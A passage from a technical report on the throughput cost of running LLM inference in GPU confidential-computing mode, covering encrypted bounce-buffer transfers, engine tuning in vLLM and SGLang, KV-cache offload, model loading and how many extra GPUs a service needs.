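| Copying from GPU to CPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 0.21 |

The delay occurs between the CPU and GPU, because CPU software has to encrypt everything it sends through the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU got only about one CPU core's worth of encryption at a time, and that adding threads didn't speed it up.

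Confidential mode also slows small transfers, because each one has a fixed setup time, and it slows commands sent to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds to submit one piece of work to a B200 GPU in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. An inference engine may submit well over a hundred pieces of work for every token it generates.

### How overlapping transfers backfire

Serving engines usually try to hide transfer time by copying data while the GPU is computing. Yin and Wang traced much of their loss to this habit in the vLLM engine, which works as follows:

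1. The GPU finishes a decode step and has one new token for each request in the batch.
2. The engine starts copying these tokens to the CPU. Without waiting for them, it prepares the next step and sends the GPU several small inputs.
3. In normal mode, the copies run side by side and the GPU can start the next step almost immediately.
4. In confidential mode, copies from the same program have to queue. A copy command that should return at once also holds up the engine's main thread until the transfer is done.
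5. The GPU sits idle while it waits for its next instructions.

Overlapping shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds in normal mode but lengthened it by about 4 in confidential mode. In one recording, 1,138 small copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Combining some of these copies or reusing their buffers barely helped, which suggests that the copies spent most of the time waiting for one another.

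The simplest remedy is to turn off overlapping, which takes a single setting. For a model with 27 billion weights, this raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode, recovering 57% of the loss. The remaining loss was almost entirely due to the lack of overlapping, since normal mode also dropped to 4,153 with the same setting.

A better remedy is to let a separate thread wait for each copy while the main thread carries on. Yin and Wang did this with about 30 lines of code. With 512 simultaneous requests, throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 in normal mode. That closes about half of the gap and reaches 92% of normal speed, though they report closing up to 92% of the gap. They had to return the hardware before they could repeat this test.

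Asad and Grunseid got a stronger result with a similar change to the SGLang engine. The unmodified engine lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on a model with eight billion weights. The modified engine lost less than 1% across a range of loads, but it was running a model with 72 billion weights, which would probably have lost less even without the change.

The two teams disagree about how much of the slowdown comes from submitting work. Asad and Grunseid calculated that vLLM submits about 185 pieces of work per step. At 12 extra microseconds each, that adds about 2.3 milliseconds, which matches the slowdown they measured. Yin and Wang found that submitting work piece by piece slowed both modes equally, and concluded that it didn't explain the slowdown in their tests. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that submission is often the larger factor. The teams used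 different software and settings, so each may be right about its own tests.

Engines can reduce submissions by recording a sequence of GPU operations as a CUDA graph and sending it as one command. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, a decode step with 181 separate submissions took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. As a single graph, it took 1.04 times as long.

Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the results. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing and whose software launched the test machines. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which is in the same business, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Phala and Confidential.ai also published the large losses they saw with unmodified software, which makes their measurements more credible. The figures under 3% come from carefully tuned systems, so a customer who installs a standard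 engine shouldn't expect them.

### Model size, batch size and prompt length

A fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. A delay of 2.3 milliseconds makes a 4.5-millisecond step about 50% longer, but a 15-millisecond step only 15% longer. Large batches and large models give the GPU more to do per step, so they usually reduce the percentage slowdown.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that an H100 in confidential mode lost 6.9% of its throughput on a model with 8 billion weights, 4.6% on one with 14 billion and nothing measurable on one with 70 billion. These results probably understate the slowdown for large models, because the 70-billion-weight model produced only 2.5 tokens per second with confidential mode on or off, which is so slow that even a substantial delay would not have been measurable.

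The number of weights in a model can also be a poor guide to how much speed it loses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a loss of 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the Qwen model is a mixture of experts that uses only about three billion of its weights for each token, so the GPU may do less work per token than with Mistral.

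Confidential inference can slow faster GPUs by a larger percentage, because they shorten the computation but not the encrypted transfers. Yin and Wang measured a speed loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, though the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

Software differences can outweigh all of this. On an H200 with Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of 8.8% when handling one request at a time. *EnclaveX* reports up to 62.8% for the same model and type of GPU, falling to 35.0% with batches of 64. Its setup used a different engine and 8-bit weights, which shorten each step, but shorter steps can't fully explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues' figures imply an extra 0.7 milliseconds per token. For that delay to cause a 62.8% loss, a normal step would have to take about 0.4 milliseconds, but reading 8 GB of weights at the H200's 4.8 TB per second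 already takes 1.7 milliseconds. The confidential setup in *EnclaveX* must therefore have added a longer delay to each token.

When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, encrypting the links between them also slows inference. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of these links by 10% to 18%. How much of this a user notices depends on how the engine divides the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, they measured a slowdown of about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, because the smaller group exchanged less data. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

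The effect of prompt length also depends on how the GPUs divide the work. When they shared the work of each attention layer, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts, because every prompt token added to the encrypted traffic. With another model whose attention layers were not shared this way, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts got longer. Longer answers also reduced the loss. On eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts, it was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers, because decode uses the links much less than prefill does.

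NVIDIA's own test ran a model with 397 billion weights on B300 GPUs, using engines with the recommended changes. Confidential inference reduced speed by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

### Moving KV caches and whole models

The largest losses occur when the GPU runs out of memory and the engine has to keep fetching data from the CPU. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran a model that needed 132 GB on an H100 with 80 GB. Throughput fell by up to 88.2% in confidential mode because the engine had to encrypt weights each time it swapped them in. Their system predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance, which kept the loss below 19.6% in their tests.

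Services that switch between models have the same problem. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues alternated between three models on one H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). They found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher in normal mode than in confidential mode, which means confidential mode reduced throughput by 31% to 41%.

A KV cache can also be too big for the GPU's memory. Yin and Wang's engine moved older entries to CPU memory and fetched them back when a user returned. On the B300, restoring 1.1 GiB raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlapping cut this to 413 milliseconds, because the restored data no longer competed with the small copies for the encrypted path. On the RTX PRO 6000, they also set the engine to save only entries that had come up at least twice. This cut the data it wrote out from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB,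 and the time to the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Loading a model takes longer too, but software can fix most of that. Copies from one CUDA context (the environment in which a program uses the GPU) run one at a time, but copies from different contexts can run in parallel. Yin and Wang prepared eight contexts in advance and divided the weights among them. Together with a faster file reader, this cut the loading time for a 59 GiB model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Loading this fast makes it much easier to add servers when demand rises.

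A direct encrypted connection without the bounce buffer would be the lasting fix, but *EnclaveX* notes that NVIDIA doesn't yet support Intel's and AMD's designs for this on its confidential GPUs.

### How many extra GPUs a service needs

Suppose a service has to produce 450,000 tokens per second at its busiest, using the 27-billion-weight model from Yin and Wang's test. Dividing this load by the throughput of one GPU, and rounding up, gives the number of GPUs:

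| Setup | Tokens per second per GPU | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | 4,522 | 100 |
| Confidential mode, default settings | 3,550 | 127 |
| Confidential mode, overlapping off | 4,104 | 110 |

The default settings lose 21.5% of throughput but require 27% more GPUs, because each additional GPU is slower too. For a loss *L*, written as a fraction, the extra capacity is:

1 ÷ (1 − *L*) − 1

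With *L* = 0.215, this gives 0.27. One changed setting would save this service 17 GPUs.

Some published percentages already include this conversion. Wang and colleagues divide the difference between normal and confidential throughput by the confidential throughput, so their headline gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% are the extra capacity needed, not the share of speed lost. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity at first, then testing with real traffic. Testing at light load isn't enough, because their Qwen model reached its maximum at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode.

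A service with idle GPUs may not need extra ones to run confidential inference. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 only 1.19 requests per second, confidential inference reduced its throughput by just 1.1%. Attestation also adds little delay, since it took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* and is normally needed only when a server starts.

For small models with little traffic, a CPU may be cheaper than a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at 2025 cloud prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX machine without a GPU. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at batches of 128, or with longer prompts.

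### Side-channel defences missing from the benchmarks

The TEEs in these tests are still vulnerable to most of the side channels described earlier. *EnclaveX* excludes side channels from its threat model, and Asad and Grunseid assume the hardware is secure. None of the benchmarks includes data-oblivious tokenizers or embedding lookups, separate KV caches for different users, or the price of a dedicated machine.

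Operators can't account for all of these measures by adding a single percentage. An oblivious tokenizer mainly delays the first token, separate caches also use up GPU memory, and a dedicated machine raises the rent without slowing the model.

The GPU results do include one defence, NVIDIA's restrictions on timers, which can slow inference. Engines use those timers to choose the fastest version of each calculation, and without reliable timings they can choose a slower one. Asad and Grunseid avoided this by switching to the GPU's global timer.

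The CPU results suggest that giving up hardware threads might slow inference only a little. Chrapek and colleagues hid the second thread of each core from their TDX virtual machine because the model ran faster that way. But hiding a thread from the virtual machine doesn't stop a hostile host from running its own code on that thread.
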